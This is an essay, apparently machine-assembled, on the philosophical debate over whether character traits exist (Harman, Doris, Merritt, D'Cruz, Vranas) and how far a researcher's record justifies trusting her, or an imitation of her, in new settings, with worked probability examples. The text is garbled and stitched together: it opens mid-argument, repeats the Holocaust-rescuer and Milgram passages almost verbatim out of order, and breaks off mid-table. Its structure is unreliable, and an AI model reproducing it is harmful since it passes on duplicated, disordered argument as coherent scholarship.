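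The history of rescuers during the Holocaust partly fits Merritt's view. The Danes and the villagers of Le Chambon in France hid or smuggled out Jews as communities, so each rescuer had the backing of neighbours. But the reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that other rescuers acted without such backing. Samuel and Pearl Oliner, who studied them, found a few stable personality types, including people with strong empathy for human beings in general. Doris distrusts this research because it relies on what the rescuers said about themselves. The reviewer answers that they were describing what they had done over a long period and had no particular reason to deceive anyone. That answer seems fair, and some people, probably not many, do keep acting well after they lose the support of those around them.

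In one of Milgram's variations, only 10% of participants obeyed fully after two colleagues refused to go on, which shows that a person's companions can affect behavior within an hour. Merritt's claim is about their influence over years, which would be hard to test by experiment.

If she is right, the first premise of the transfer argument is doubtful. On her account, Alice really is honest, but Alice's honesty gives nobody grounds to predict what she would do without her colleagues.

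## What do situationist philosophers conclude, and how do defenders of character reply?

A seminarian who stops to help a stranger unless he is badly late has a stable disposition, but few people would call it compassion, because they expect a compassionate man to stop even when he is late. Gilbert Harman and John Doris, the philosophers who did most to bring the experiments into ethics, argue that hardly anybody meets this standard. They were criticizing virtue ethics, the tradition descending from Aristotle that puts traits such as courage and honesty at the centre of morality. Aristotle called good character "firm and unchangeable" and thought it showed best in the hardest circumstances. People who have never read him assume much the same when they recommend a colleague as honest.

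### From conduct to character

Doris (1998), in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, calls a trait robust if it withstands pressure to act otherwise. Doris (2002), in *Lack of Character*, attacks a wider view he calls globalism (defined in ch. 2). Globalists expect traits to be consistent as well as stable, and good traits to go together, so that an honest person is probably loyal too. Doris accepts a version of stability but rejects consistency and the claim that good traits go together.

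He also proposes as a test that if a person has a trait, she will act accordingly in situations that call for it with a probability "markedly above chance". Doris admits that this is vague, and adds that some situations test people much better than others. If everybody at a party is chatty, one guest's chatter is no evidence that he is outgoing. Doris calls a situation diagnostic when it is unfavourable enough to the conduct in question that people differ in how they act. By this standard, Alice's honest reports on experiments that went well are weak evidence of her honesty, and an honest report on the experiment that ended her own project would be much better evidence.

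Drawing on Harman, Doris and the reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we can set out the situationist argument like this:

1. If most people had global traits such as compassion, systematic observation would find most of them acting compassionately across many kinds of situation that call for it, including unfavourable ones.
2. Systematic observation finds instead that their conduct shifts with hurry, with passive companions and with an experimenter's orders.
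3. So most people do not have such traits.
4. People go on believing in these traits because they overlook situations when they explain conduct.
5. Anyone who wants people to behave well should therefore put less effort into building character and more into arranging situations.

Harman and Doris rested most of this argument on compassion, because psychologists have studied helping far more than other moral conduct, and they expected research on other virtues to turn out the same way. They were struck by how slight the influences on helping were. The argument from slight influences has lost its best example, the dime in the phone booth. However, a global trait, as Doris defines it, has to withstand heavy pressure as well as trivial distractions, so Milgram's obedience results count against widespread robust compassion even if no trivial cue has any effect. The conclusion is about most people,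 and Doris grants that the experiments are compatible with a few people really being virtuous or vicious.

### Why people go on believing in traits

People commit what psychologists call the fundamental attribution error when they explain an action by the agent's character and overlook features of the situation that helped produce it. Harman (2009), in *Skepticism about Character Traits*, suspects that this error is why it seems obvious that character exists. He compares people who trust their impressions of character to psychotherapists who are sure, from personal experience alone, that their own kind of therapy works.

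The psychologist John Sabini and his colleagues replied in 2001 that the really fundamental error is to believe in a fundamental attribution error, because nobody has said clearly what mistake observers are supposed to be making. But they agreed that observers often infer traits from too little evidence. Clarke, in *The fundamental attribution error and Harman's case against character traits*, doubts that the effects psychologists find in experiments pervade everyday judgements of people.

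Doris has another explanation, which doesn't depend on how this dispute turns out. Most people live within a fairly narrow range of situations, and even close friends may see each other only on a limited number of similar occasions. The regularity they notice in each other is real, but it may come from their regular circumstances. Even a colleague who never made the attribution error would be judging Alice only by her conduct at the office.

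### How far Harman and Doris go

Harman made the more sweeping claims. Kupperman (2001), in *The Indispensability of Character*, quotes him as writing that a person of seemingly good character will do pretty much what anyone else would do in exactly the same situation, allowing for random variation. In the abstract of his 1999 paper on the subject, listed on PhilArchive, Harman wrote that there is no evidence that people have character traits in the relevant sense. Croom (2014) quotes a 2000 paper in which Harman urged people to "abandon all talk of virtue and character". By 2009 he was more careful, writing that social psychology does not demonstrate that there are no character traits, and only undermines people's confidence that there obviously are.

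Doris summed up his view as "people typically lack character", but he called that a crude way to put it. He believes in local traits, which are dispositions that stay stable over time but belong to a particular kind of situation. For example, a woman might be reliably honest about her expenses but evasive about missed deadlines. Doris calls personality fragmented, meaning that it is a collection of many such traits, some admirable and some not. Vranas goes further, arguing that most people are neither good, nor bad, nor anything in between, because they would behave admirably in many situations and deplorably in many others.

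If Harman's early claim were true, vetting Alice for honesty before hiring her would be nearly pointless, because any other researcher would behave as she does. If Doris is right, her record is good evidence of how she will behave as long as her circumstances stay similar.

But it's unclear in what respect the situations must be similar. A reviewer of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Doris never gives a satisfactory account of what counts as a situation, and so leaves open how narrow a local trait is. Alice might be honest at work, or honest about money, or honest about money when somebody will check. Doris thinks the traits are probably very fine-grained, so that a person might help reliably in one situation and fail to help in another that looks almost the same. If he's right, Alice could behave differently after a transfer to the office next door. Hartshorne and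 May's study of schoolchildren suggests that traits aren't quite that narrow, since most of the children who copied from an answer key did so again in a similar exam half a year later.

Doris also draws practical advice from his view. Suppose a colleague with whom you have long flirted invites you to dinner while your spouse is away. Someone who trusts her own character goes, sure that nothing will happen. Doris advises staying at home, because sincerely valuing fidelity beforehand is a poor guide to how one will act after drinking wine. Montmarquet (2003), in *Moral Character and Social Science Research*, makes a point that fits this advice better than he may have intended. He pays his bills on the first of each month, while a richer neighbour sinks into debt by spending lavishly on mistresses. In the neighbour's position Montmarquet might behave more as the neighbour does, but his character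 is part of the reason he isn't in that position. Psychologists assign people to situations, so their experiments miss this side of character. But character that works by keeping people out of certain situations doesn't protect someone whom others have placed in one she would have avoided.

### Merritt on the company people keep

In *Virtue Ethics and Situationist Personality Psychology* (2000), Maria Merritt agrees with the situationists that people rarely have traits that hold up against every contrary pressure, but she doesn't think virtue requires such traits. Her view, which owes more to David Hume than to Aristotle, is that virtue requires a person to act well consistently in the life they actually lead. That consistency may depend on friends, colleagues and institutions that keep expecting and rewarding good conduct, but Merritt doesn't think this makes it less valuable.

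On Merritt's conception, traits belong to people in a social setting and imply nothing about what those people would do elsewhere. Harman illustrates this with Nazi Germany. Perhaps Germans who failed to resist the persecution of the Jews were horrible people because of what they did. Citizens of Connecticut were not horrible in the same way, even if they would have done the same in Germany. Alfano takes a related view in a 2013 book, arguing that virtue requires social reinforcement and that adults become more generous if others tell them they are generous.

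The history of rescuers during the Holocaust partly supports Merritt's view. The Danes and the villagers of Le Chambon in France rescued Jews as communities, so each rescuer had the support of neighbours. But the reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that other rescuers acted without a communal effort. Samuel and Pearl Oliner, who studied them, found a small number of stable personality types, including people with strong empathy for human beings in general. Doris distrusts this research because it relies on what the rescuers said about themselves. The reviewer replies that the rescuers were describing what they had done over a long period and had no particular reason to deceive anyone. That seems a fair answer, and some people, though probably not many, do keep acting well when those around them don't.

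In one of Milgram's variations, the share of participants who obeyed fully fell to 10% when two fellow participants refused to go on. This shows that company affects behavior within an hour, but Merritt's claim is about its effect over years, and an experiment that long would be hard to run.

If she is right, the first premise of the transfer argument is doubtful. Alice may be thoroughly honest among her colleagues, but that would give nobody grounds to predict what she would do without them.

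### Whether the tests were fair

Sreenivasan (2002), in *Errors about errors*, accepts the experimental data but disputes what they measure. He thinks the experiments don't account for how the subject understood the situation or whether he had good reason to act as he did, and that they include conduct that has little to do with the trait. For example, researchers have counted a child's pocketing of stray change as dishonest, though this hardly seems central to honesty.

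Rachana Kamtekar, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents her argument, objects to the situationists' idea of consistency. Aristotelian virtues are dispositions to respond appropriately in judgement and feeling as well as action, and they require practical wisdom. A virtuous person's conduct is consistent with her own values and plans, but it may look erratic to someone who doesn't know them. For example, a researcher who withholds one result and rushes another into print may be following a single policy about which findings are dangerous.

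Montmarquet sides with the situationists on this point, replying that seeing when somebody needs help is part of being compassionate. If a seminarian walks past a groaning man without registering the man's distress, it would be odd to call the seminarian compassionate relative to his own view of the scene. Doris makes a similar point against philosophers who locate virtue in moral perception. Hurry seems to have dulled some students' perception, so perception varies with the situation too. Kamtekar may well be right about what consistency is, but if so, anyone deciding whether to rely on Alice needs to know her values and plans in some detail, not just a list of her good deeds.

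Webber (2006), in *Virtue, character and situation*, argues that the data count against traditional traits only if we think of a trait as a simple habit of responding to a stimulus. He thinks of a trait as a tendency to feel an inclination of a certain strength, which other inclinations may outweigh. Milgram's participants showed great strain, so they evidently felt compassion, but they also deferred to an experimenter who seemed to know what was proper in a laboratory. This explains both their obedience and their distress, and it fits the idea that each person has a threshold. Webber's account keeps traits real but makes behaviour harder to predict. To foresee what Alice will do, her employers would have to know the strength of her honesty and of every inclination that might oppose it, some of which she may never have had occasion to show.

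Piovarchy (2022), in *Situationism and trait-eliciting situations*, objects to the tests for a different reason. Factors such as stress, ambiguity and unfamiliarity make people worse at recognizing and responding to many sorts of reasons, and he thinks this impairment best explains why many participants failed to do the right thing. If so, some of the experiments are poor tests of character, just as a tightrope is a poor test of whether somebody can walk.

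This is a good defence of the participants, who may deserve less blame than they usually get, but it is less help to anyone who wants to rely on them. If stress stops Alice from noticing a flaw in a safety argument, the flaw still gets through, whatever we conclude about her character. It is also awkward to cite Aristotle in support of this defence, because he thought the brave are identified by standing firm in the most terrifying crisis.

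### Whether virtue is rare

Aristotelians probably most often reply that virtue is rare, as Plato and Aristotle thought. If only a few people are virtuous, a virtue ethicist would expect most people to fail the experiments that situationists cite. This reply concedes that most people lack the virtues but denies that Aristotle's ethics depends on their having them. Doris objects that the concession makes virtue ethics much less attractive. Its advocates have offered a realistic psychology and a programme of moral education, but a theory about a few exemplary people gives most people neither.

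Rarity creates a more practical difficulty for anyone choosing a researcher to copy. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one researcher in twenty is robustly honest, and that in ordinary office conditions the robustly honest never lie and 90% of the others don't either. If Alice has told no lies for years, the chance that she is robustly honest rises only from 5% to about 5.5%. If she then passes a diagnostic test that only a third of the others would pass, the chance rises to about 15%. Passing three such tests in all would raise it to 61%, if the results were independent. So it is possible in principle to find rare people, but only by putting them in situations where most would fail, and an ordinary career contains few of those.

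### Mixed traits, averages and if-then profiles

Other defenders of character accept that most people lack the classical virtues and try to say what they have instead. Christian Miller thinks that most people have mixed traits, which are global because they operate across many kinds of situation, but are neither virtues nor vices because they contain both good and bad dispositions. For example, someone may sincerely want to relieve suffering but also fear making a fool of himself. If he hears a cry for help while alone, he goes to see what has happened, but his fear stops him when he is with a stranger who calmly carries on filling in a questionnaire. Sabini and his colleague Maury Silver have argued that fear of embarrassment is central to explaining such results, and that people don't realize how strongly it moves them.

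Doris could say that a mixed trait is only a bundle of local traits under one name, but the two views predict different things. Local traits are tied to kinds of situation, so if a man fails to help when he is beside passive strangers, observers can infer little about how he acts elsewhere. If the cause is a general dread of embarrassment, he will probably also fail to ask the obvious question in a meeting. Miller's account therefore lets observers use behavior in one setting to predict behavior in another, provided that they have identified the motive correctly.

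William Fleeson, a personality psychologist, treats a trait as a distribution of momentary states. Everyone is talkative at some times and quiet at others, but an extravert is talkative more often. On this view, a person's individual acts vary enormously while their average stays much the same. In 2014, a group led by Eranda Jayawickreme that included Fleeson used this view to defend virtue ethics. Their defense refined Seymour Epstein's older argument that traits show up in a person's behavior overall, not in every episode.

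Some arithmetic shows how a stable average can coexist with erratic acts. Take the correlation of .23 between different tests of the schoolchildren's honesty, and suppose that any two situations correlate to that degree. Then the average of a person's conduct over n situations correlates with her average over n others at

n × .23 / (1 + (n − 1) × .23).

For 25 situations this comes to a very high .88. But her average over the 25 correlates with a single further act at only .45, and no amount of observation could raise that correlation above .48, the square root of .23. An employer who watches Alice long enough can learn a great deal about how honest she will be on the whole, but much less about whether she will be honest on a particular occasion. The calculation also assumes that future situations come from the same pool as past ones.

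Whether a good average is enough depends on the trait. Alfano, in *Epistemic Situationism*, objects that some virtues tolerate almost no lapses, and nobody would credit a man with self-control because he abstained from abusing children on 364 days of the year. Jayawickreme and colleagues concede this, but count honesty and fairness among the everyday virtues for which an average is enough. An average is probably enough for small courtesies, but not for a safety researcher who reports accurately nineteen times and then falsifies the one evaluation that mattered.

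Alfano also reports that in a Milgram-style experiment published in 2015, people who scored high on agreeableness and conscientiousness were more willing to go on shocking an innocent stranger. Jayawickreme and colleagues associate these two Big Five personality traits with virtues such as compassion and reliability, but considerate and dutiful people may also act that way towards whoever gives the orders.

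Walter Mischel, whose 1968 book started the debate over traits, complained that readers had misread him as saying that people show no consistencies. With Yuichi Shoda he developed a model in which each person has a stable profile of if-then patterns. If a situation has a certain feature, she tends to respond in a certain way, so her conduct varies across situations while the pattern stays the same. The features that matter are the ones that mean something to her, rather than those an outsider would list. A man may react defensively to criticism both at the bowling alley and at the office, although the two places have little else in common.

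Evidence for the model comes from a summer camp, where Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright recorded how children behaved in five situations, such as when another child teased them or an adult warned them. One child would lash out verbally when teased and another would not. Alfano reports that their consistency coefficients ranged from .19 for friendliness to .47 for verbal aggression. These are higher than psychologists often find but far too low to predict particular acts with confidence. He also stresses that Shoda and Mischel describe their model as a deliberately content-free framework for building theories, and that philosophers who cite it as support for virtue have therefore misunderstood it. The psychologist John Johnson complained more harshly that the model merely relabels beliefs and desires in jargon.

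Even so, the model gives practical guidance. An employer who follows it will find out how Alice behaves when she is criticized, bored or sure that she is right, and will ask which of these conditions a new job contains. Doris could accept all of this, because an if-then pattern is very close to a local trait. The important improvement is that the person's own understanding of a situation determines which situations count as similar.

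### Doris's argument from effect sizes

In *Character Trouble* (2022), Doris supplemented his reading of particular experiments with an argument about the size of effects in psychology generally. As Romero reconstructs it, if people displayed their traits consistently across situations, measures of the traits would correlate strongly with conduct, but the correlations typically don't exceed .3. Anton Kühberger and colleagues found that values around .3 are the most common in published psychology. Larger values are scarce in personality research, and the studies that obtain them tend not to measure conduct across situations. Doris therefore concludes that you "can't squeeze robust traits out of r≤.3", and he expects that future research won't find the missing consistency either.

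This argument is strong because it doesn't depend on any single study. Romero objects to the label "small to medium" and also points out that the argument threatens Doris's own position. If the effects in personality and social psychology are at best modest, the effects of situations are modest too, and it is hard to maintain that situations have a disproportionate influence. Studies whose methods the researchers registered in advance tend to find even smaller effects, and Romero suspects that this applies to situations as much as to traits.

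Romero would have Doris rely on the gap between what people expect and what happens. Someone would then have to put the expectation in numbers and say whose it is, since a virtue ethicist presumably expects more of character than other people do. Some numbers exist for situations. Milgram asked people how far they themselves would go, and Doris reports that their answers averaged about 150 volts, with nobody predicting they would go beyond 300. The actual average in a standard version of the experiment was 360. There are fewer numbers for traits. Doris's 2002 book describes experiments in which people expect much more consistency than there is, but Romero wants to know how much more, on a scale that allows a comparison with .3.

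Romero's demand seems right, and anyone who vets a researcher can meet it. Suppose again that half of all researchers would admit an embarrassing error. A correlation of .3 is enough for an employer who only hopes that vetting will improve on those odds, since it raises the chance to 65%. If he expects a vetted researcher to admit the error 99 times in 100, he needs a correlation of about .98, which is far higher than any found in personality psychology.

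### Care and open-mindedness

Epistemic situationism extends the sceptical argument to intellectual traits, such as carefulness and openness to objections, which even an honest researcher can lack. Alfano, who introduced it in 2012, presents it as one of three claims that cannot all be true. The claims are that most people know quite a lot, that knowledge is true belief reached through intellectual virtues such as open-mindedness, and that most people's intellectual dispositions aren't virtues, because trivial and irrelevant influences sway them. Alfano keeps the third. He sees no reason to doubt people's eyesight and hearing in normal conditions, but he thinks that much everyday reasoning relies on unreliable shortcuts, such as judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. He also thinks that traits like intellectual courage are local, meaning that people have them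 only in particular kinds of situation.

His best example of a local trait is the courage to disagree as long as the opposition is not unanimous. Solomon Asch found in the 1950s that many people would go along with a group's plainly wrong answer about the length of a line, but far fewer did so when one other person dissented. A record of outspokenness in a department with two or three habitual dissenters may therefore be weak evidence of what Alice would do as the only dissenter.

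Alfano has since examined how well the evidence he relied on replicates. Social influences like those Asch studied hold up, though they are weaker than first reported, and so do the shortcuts in reasoning. The effects of mood, on which he had based the idea that some people are open-minded only when cheerful, are harder to reproduce. So a researcher's employers have more reason to worry about the people around her than about her mood.

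Competence may be local too. Doris cites work by the psychologist Stephen Ceci on how often abilities fail to transfer between closely related areas. Someone who is good at mathematics in a classroom, for example, may not be good at similar calculations on the job.

Duncan Pritchard and John Turri reply to Alfano with accounts of knowledge that require less of the knower. For Pritchard, someone who asks a knowledgeable passer-by the way to a landmark comes to know the way with very little intellectual effort, because the environment is friendly. Alfano thinks this standard is too low, since a student who has the teacher strike out two of four answers, and then picks correctly between the remaining two on little more than a hunch, would count as knowing the answer. Whether or not such cases count as knowledge, Pritchard's examples give much of the credit for true beliefs to the surroundings.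 If Alice's results are good partly because reviewers catch her mistakes, her colleagues have been trusting the reviewers as well as Alice.

### What each account predicts after a move

Suppose Alice takes a job at a laboratory in another country, where she knows nobody, the customs differ and no one checks her work. On Harman's early view, her new employers should ignore her references and ask how people generally behave in that laboratory. Doris would expect her to act as before wherever the new work closely resembles the old, and otherwise to follow the local norm. An Aristotelian who thinks virtue is rare would say that the move won't affect her conduct if she is one of the few virtuous people, and that her record doesn't show whether she is.

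Miller, and Mischel and Shoda, would expect Alice's motives and if-then patterns to stay the same when she moves to the new laboratory. Somebody who had studied those motives and patterns could predict how she would respond to criticism there, because she has faced criticism before, but not how she would respond to a kind of temptation she had never faced. Fleeson's account implies that her average conduct will stay the same if the new job presents much the same mix of situations, but will get worse if it presents more opportunities to cheat, even though Alice herself has not changed.

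Piovarchy's and Merritt's accounts differ on when Alice will do worst. Piovarchy thinks unfamiliarity impairs judgement, so his account implies that she will do worst in her first weeks and recover as she settles in. Merritt's account implies that old habits may keep her honest for a while, but that her honesty will weaken as the influence of her former colleagues fades, unless new colleagues take their place. Both effects could occur in the same person, in which case a supervisor who visited after three months might see her at her best.

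## How far does a good record justify trust in new surroundings?

If nobody can say how Alice will behave after a move, her new employers may wonder whether they can trust her. D'Cruz (2015) argues in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Moral Consequence of Consistency* that a consistent situationist has to say they can't. He thinks the experiments don't support such sweeping scepticism about character, but he grants it for the sake of argument and asks what living by it would involve. He argues that we would have to give up trust as well as talk of character, whereas Doris had presented his view as a modest revision that would leave most of ordinary morality alone.

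### Trust and hedging

On D'Cruz's account, trusting someone partly means expecting her to come through even if the situation changes, unless the change would excuse a failure. Suppose some parents believe that their babysitter would neglect the child if her friends dropped in. The friends live in a distant country, so a visit is about as unlikely as the babysitter's having an aneurysm. Nobody would blame her if she collapsed, but the parents would be indignant if she ignored the child to talk to her friends, because that would show she wasn't committed to the job. D'Cruz concludes that, however safe the child is in practice, these parents don't trust the babysitter but only rely on her as they do on their household appliances.

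A situationist can't have the expectation that D'Cruz describes, because she doesn't believe that people have dispositions that carry over from one kind of situation to another. She can offer only what he calls "s-trust". Someone who s-trusts Alice counts on her only within a narrow range of situations, and even a small, morally irrelevant change removes the grounds for doing so. If Alice then fails, the s-truster may be disappointed, as people are when they lose the lottery, but has no reason to feel betrayed.

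If you merely s-trust someone, it is sensible to hedge, which means giving something up now to limit the loss if he fails. In D'Cruz's example, Ingrid has promised her dinner guests macaroons, and Seth has promised her not to eat the last of them. If Ingrid buys ice cream on the way home in case he eats them, she doesn't trust him. D'Cruz also reads Doris's advice about the flirtatious colleague as a hedge against oneself. People often hedge against particular weaknesses without harm. But situationism is a thesis about nearly everybody, so a situationist has to hedge whenever the stakes are high, and D'Cruz holds that this general policy is incompatible with trust. He also thinks it is irresponsible to invite others to rely on you if you doubt that you can live up to it. *Promises and Consistency* (2017), which he wrote with Rachel Cohon, argues that anyone who thinks human beings lack consistency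 cannot make a promise in good faith.

### Replies open to a situationist

D'Cruz's situationist might answer that Ingrid can rely on Seth's record, since he has never let her down over a dinner party. Sensible people already limit their trust in this way, because a colleague who is punctual for meetings may be late to collect the children. D'Cruz accepts trust that is limited to a domain, and even allows that someone might trust a friend's discretion except when the friend has been drinking. But he denies that anyone could state the limits of s-trust beforehand. Seth might fail because these macaroons are unusually good, because his blood sugar is low, or because a guest reminds him of his mother. If Ingrid trusts him except under a long list of odd pressures, most of them unknown to either of them, she does not recognizably trust him.

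That argument depends on how odd the pressures are. D'Cruz takes his examples from the experiments philosophers were citing at the time: finding a dime, smelling baked bread, hearing a lawn mower. Findings about such incidental cues have generally replicated poorly. The best-supported influences are orders from an authority, colleagues who refuse to go along, haste and passive companions. The list of exceptions is then much shorter than D'Cruz supposes, and Alice's employers could write most of it down in advance.

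D'Cruz considers a situationist who makes local traits broader, so that people know the traits' boundaries and can arrange their lives to stay inside them. He objects that this would be a major revision of situationism. It would, but somebody deciding whether to rely on Alice can welcome the revision whether or not the result still counts as situationism. His more serious objection is that people can't always avoid the situations in which their good traits fail. An imitation is worse placed than a person here. Alice can turn down a post that she thinks would corrupt her, but the people who run the imitation decide where it works, so they are the ones who must choose its situations carefully.

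Another reply appeals to what the philosopher Philip Pettit calls trust-responsiveness. People want the good opinion of those who trust them, so they do what they are trusted to do. D'Cruz answers that if this mechanism were strong enough, it would produce the very consistency that situationists deny, and that conduct with this motive earns no gratitude. Neither objection matters to a laboratory, which does not need the motives to be admirable. But the mechanism needs an audience whose opinion the person cares about, so it would presumably weaken among strangers, as Merritt would predict.

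A situationist might also keep trusting people because the illusion is so valuable. D'Cruz replies that believing in a friend beyond the evidence is very different from believing in him against it, and that the second is irresponsible when a mistake would harm other people. Situationists do allow that a few exceptional people are consistent, but this isn't enough unless someone can identify them.

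### Whether safe research needs trust in this sense

Some philosophers would say that D'Cruz asks for too much. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls risk-assessment views, to trust a person is to judge that relying on her carries little risk, and to rely on her accordingly. Critics object that this fails to distinguish trust from mere reliance. But low risk is what matters to a laboratory that wants sound safety research, and the laboratory gains nothing from being entitled to resentment when the research turns out to be wrong.

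D'Cruz's notion is also too weak in one respect. The babysitter's aneurysm excuses her, but the child is left just as alone as if the babysitter had gone out with her friends. A laboratory likewise has to worry as much about excusable failures, such as a flaw that Alice misses under stress, as about inexcusable ones.

D'Cruz later drew much the same distinction himself. D'Cruz, Kidder and Varshney (2022), in *The Empathy Gap*, describe a woman whose credit score collapsed after she missed three payments while living with an abusive partner. Whether she had an excuse matters a great deal to whether she is untrustworthy, but not to a lender who only wants to forecast repayment. They grant that algorithms may often forecast better than people do, and cite a model that predicted who would abscond better than almost all human bail judges, using only a defendant's age and past missed court dates.

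A laboratory that asks about Alice wants a forecast, but a record alone can mislead a forecaster too. D'Cruz and colleagues imagine a friend who turns up at the airport as he promised, but only because the radio happened to mention airports that morning. This adds a kept promise to his record, yet anyone who knew the story would be slower to count on him. They accept that a track record is sufficient evidence about an AI system in some domains, such as spotting melanomas or choosing chess moves, where it's comparatively easy to find out who was right. That is harder in research that no benchmark can check.

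So a laboratory loses little by giving up trust in D'Cruz's full sense, provided that it can hedge. Ingrid's ice cream is a good hedge because guests will eat it instead. But hedging is hardest in the kind of work that made an imitation of Alice attractive. Someone who has acted on a mistaken assurance that a powerful system is safe may have no substitute, and to check the assurance beforehand she would need the same judgement she wanted from Alice.

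Hedging may also make people less trustworthy. A trustworthy person gives weight to the thought that somebody is counting on her, and D'Cruz suggests that this thought loses its force when everyone around her visibly has a backup plan. D'Cruz and colleagues cite work by Slepian and Ames, who found that people playing a game of trust and deception tended to act as they expected others to judge them. This is weak evidence for a general effect. If the effect is real, though, a faithful imitation of Alice would also become less conscientious if its supervisors treated it as a suspect.

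### What a long record predicts

Suppose that Alice's employers settle for a forecast. Let r be the correlation between any two single acts in different situations, and let n be the number of her acts on record. If every pair of situations is correlated to the same degree, the average of those n acts correlates with the average of n others at n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r), the formula used earlier for the schoolchildren, and with one new act at

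√n × r / √(1 + (n − 1) × r).

As n grows, this second figure approaches √r and never exceeds it.

If r is, for illustration, 0.2 and the record covers 20 acts, the first formula gives 4 / 4.8, or about 0.83, so the record is an excellent guide to how Alice will behave on average over 20 further occasions. The second gives only about 0.41 for the next single act, and no record, however long, would raise it above 0.45. With r at 0.2, something lasting about the person accounts for a fifth of the variation in any one act, and the rest comes from the occasion. A long record averages out the peculiarities of past occasions but can't predict those of the next one.

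In the earlier example, half of all researchers would admit an embarrassing error. An employer who chose from the better half of the 20-act records would raise his chance of picking such a researcher from 50% to about 70%. Endlessly long records would raise it to about 72%. Twenty varied observations therefore provide most of the information a record can give about a single decision, and decades of similar observations would add very little.

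If anything, the figure of 0.2 is too high. *Against Moral Character Evaluations* (Vranas 2009) draws on several old studies for average correlations between people's behavior in different situations. The average was .19 for punctuality among 307 college students and .14 for introversion among 51 "problem boys". Among 63 undergraduates whom a researcher followed for ten weeks, it was .08 for conscientiousness and .05 for friendliness. At .08, even an endless record would correlate with a single act at no more than .28.

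These sums also assume that the new situations resemble the ones sampled. Vranas shows what happens otherwise. Suppose that acts of honesty at school correlate at .3 with each other, and so do acts of honesty at parties, but that an act at school correlates with an act at a party at only .1. The average of n school acts then correlates with the average of n party acts at

n × .1 / (1 + (n − 1) × .3).

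However large n becomes, this never rises above .1 / .3, or one third. By the same reasoning, an endless record from school would correlate at most √.3, about .55, with one more act at school, but at most .1 / √.3, about .18, with one act at a party. The employer's chance of avoiding the embarrassing error would then be at most 77% in a familiar kind of situation and 59% in the other kind, against 50% for a candidate picked at random.

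Vranas offers some evidence that averaging over many tests produces weaker correlations in practice than hoped. Hartshorne and his colleagues combined 23 tests of honesty into one score, did the same for tests of cooperation, inhibition and persistence, and found correlations of only about .05 to .36 between the combined scores. Because these scores measured different qualities, the result counts against the idea that good traits go together, but it is weak evidence about whether honesty in one situation predicts honesty in another.

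### Finding the exceptional candidate

An employer might hope to do better by looking for one of the few people whose honesty doesn't depend on the setting. Let p be the share of such people among the candidates, a the share of them who pass some test, and b the share of everybody else who pass it. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a candidate who passes is one of the exceptional people is

p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b).

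The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that 20% of candidates, rather than the one in twenty supposed earlier, are honest in any setting, apart from rare lapses. If they are vetted in a supportive setting, 95% of the honest candidates pass and so do 90% of the others. Passing then raises the chance that a candidate is honest from 20% to .19 / .91, or about 21%. If they are given a stressful test instead, 90% of the honest candidates pass and only 30% of the others do. Passing that test raises the chance from 20% to .18 / .42, or about 43%.

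Only the ratio of a to b matters here. It is 3 for the stressful test and about 1.06 for the ordinary vetting, so one stressful test is worth about 20 independent rounds of ordinary vetting, and rounds in the same office are not independent. A candidate who fails the stressful test has only about a 3% chance of being one of the exceptional people, compared with 11% for one who fails the ordinary vetting.

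This calculation, like the one about averages, assumes that the new situations resemble those sampled. If the stress in the test came from a deadline, some of the 30% may have passed because deadlines don't bother them, and they might still give way to flattery or fear. Vranas would be more pessimistic. He argues that what we learn about a particular person should hardly change our estimate of whether she acts admirably in some situations and deplorably in others. Her acts in different situations may depend on one another, but he thinks that, given present methods of prediction, we should treat them as nearly independent. The example avoids his conclusion by assuming that a fifth of candidates behave alike everywhere, and the main dispute is over whether the true share is anything like that.

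### How well people judge one another

Few employers run stressful tests. Most interview the candidate and ask people who know her. The interview is probably the weaker of the two, since Pascual-Ezama, Muñoz and Prelec (2021) note in *Do Not Tell Me More; You Are Honest* that only a few studies have found that people detect dishonesty better than chance.

Acquaintances are better judges of character. Westra's *In Defense of Ordinary Moral Character Judgment* gathers the evidence, much of it from a questionnaire scale called Honesty-Humility, which asks, for example, whether a person would be tempted to use counterfeit money if he were sure of getting away with it. Self-ratings correlated with others' ratings at .52 to .54 among college students who knew each other well, and at .43 to .5 in more varied groups. Cohen, Panter and colleagues (2013), in *Agreement and Similarity in Self-Other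 Perceptions of Moral Character*, found that people project their own level of moral character onto their peers, so an honest referee tends to overrate a dishonest colleague. Even so, the peers were reasonably accurate, and both self-ratings and peer ratings correlated with delinquency, unethical decisions and harmful behaviour at work.

Westra argues that this much agreement would be surprising if, as Christian Miller thinks, most people have mixed traits for which we lack words. He imagines doctors who know of only two viruses, both rare, while a third with some symptoms of each is spreading. The doctors would constantly contradict one another's diagnoses. People mostly agree about character, so he infers that words like "honest" and "kind" refer to real traits.

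However, observers can also agree because they have all seen a person in the same surroundings. If Alice's workplace keeps her honest, her colleagues will agree that she is honest. Successful predictions are better evidence. Westra cites a study in which other people's ratings of someone's honesty and humility predicted how fairly he would divide money in an experimental game, which his friends would rarely see him do. Connelly and Ones (2010), in *An other perspective on personality*, combined many earlier studies and found that observers' ratings predicted academic achievement and job performance substantially better than self-ratings. They also found that observers who are close to a person are more accurate about many of her traits, but only minimally more accurate about traits that carry a strong judgement of good or bad, such as agreeableness. Alice's best friend may therefore know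 much more than her colleagues about how anxious she is, but little more about how good she is.

Westra concedes that character judgements also have a limited range. The experiments on helping mostly tested kindness to strangers, whereas people form their opinions of each other from conduct among family, friends and colleagues. In studies where people kept diaries of their lies, most lies were minor, and people told the great majority of these to casual acquaintances. They considered lies to those close to them more serious and felt worse about telling them. Westra takes this as a sign that people hold themselves to a standard of honesty that varies with social distance. His defence therefore supports Alice's referees on how she treats them, but he accepts that such judgements are probably less reliable about how she would treat people outside her circle.

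The evidence is even worse for unusual emergencies. Latané and Darley found that measures of traits such as authoritarianism and acceptance of social responsibility did not predict who would help. Vranas cites Thomas Blass's review of the obedience experiments, which concluded that personality can predict obedience, but that some of the findings are contradictory or weak.

### Choosing a person and choosing a setting

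The invented numbers can also show how much an employer gains from vetting and how much from controlling the setting. Suppose the imitation behaves exactly as its original would, and the pass rates above are its chances of acting honestly in a supportive setting and in a stressful one. Its chance of acting honestly on a given occasion is then as follows.

| What the laboratory knows about the original | Supportive setting | Stressful setting |
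|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91% | 42% |
| Passed ordinary vetting | 91% | 43% |
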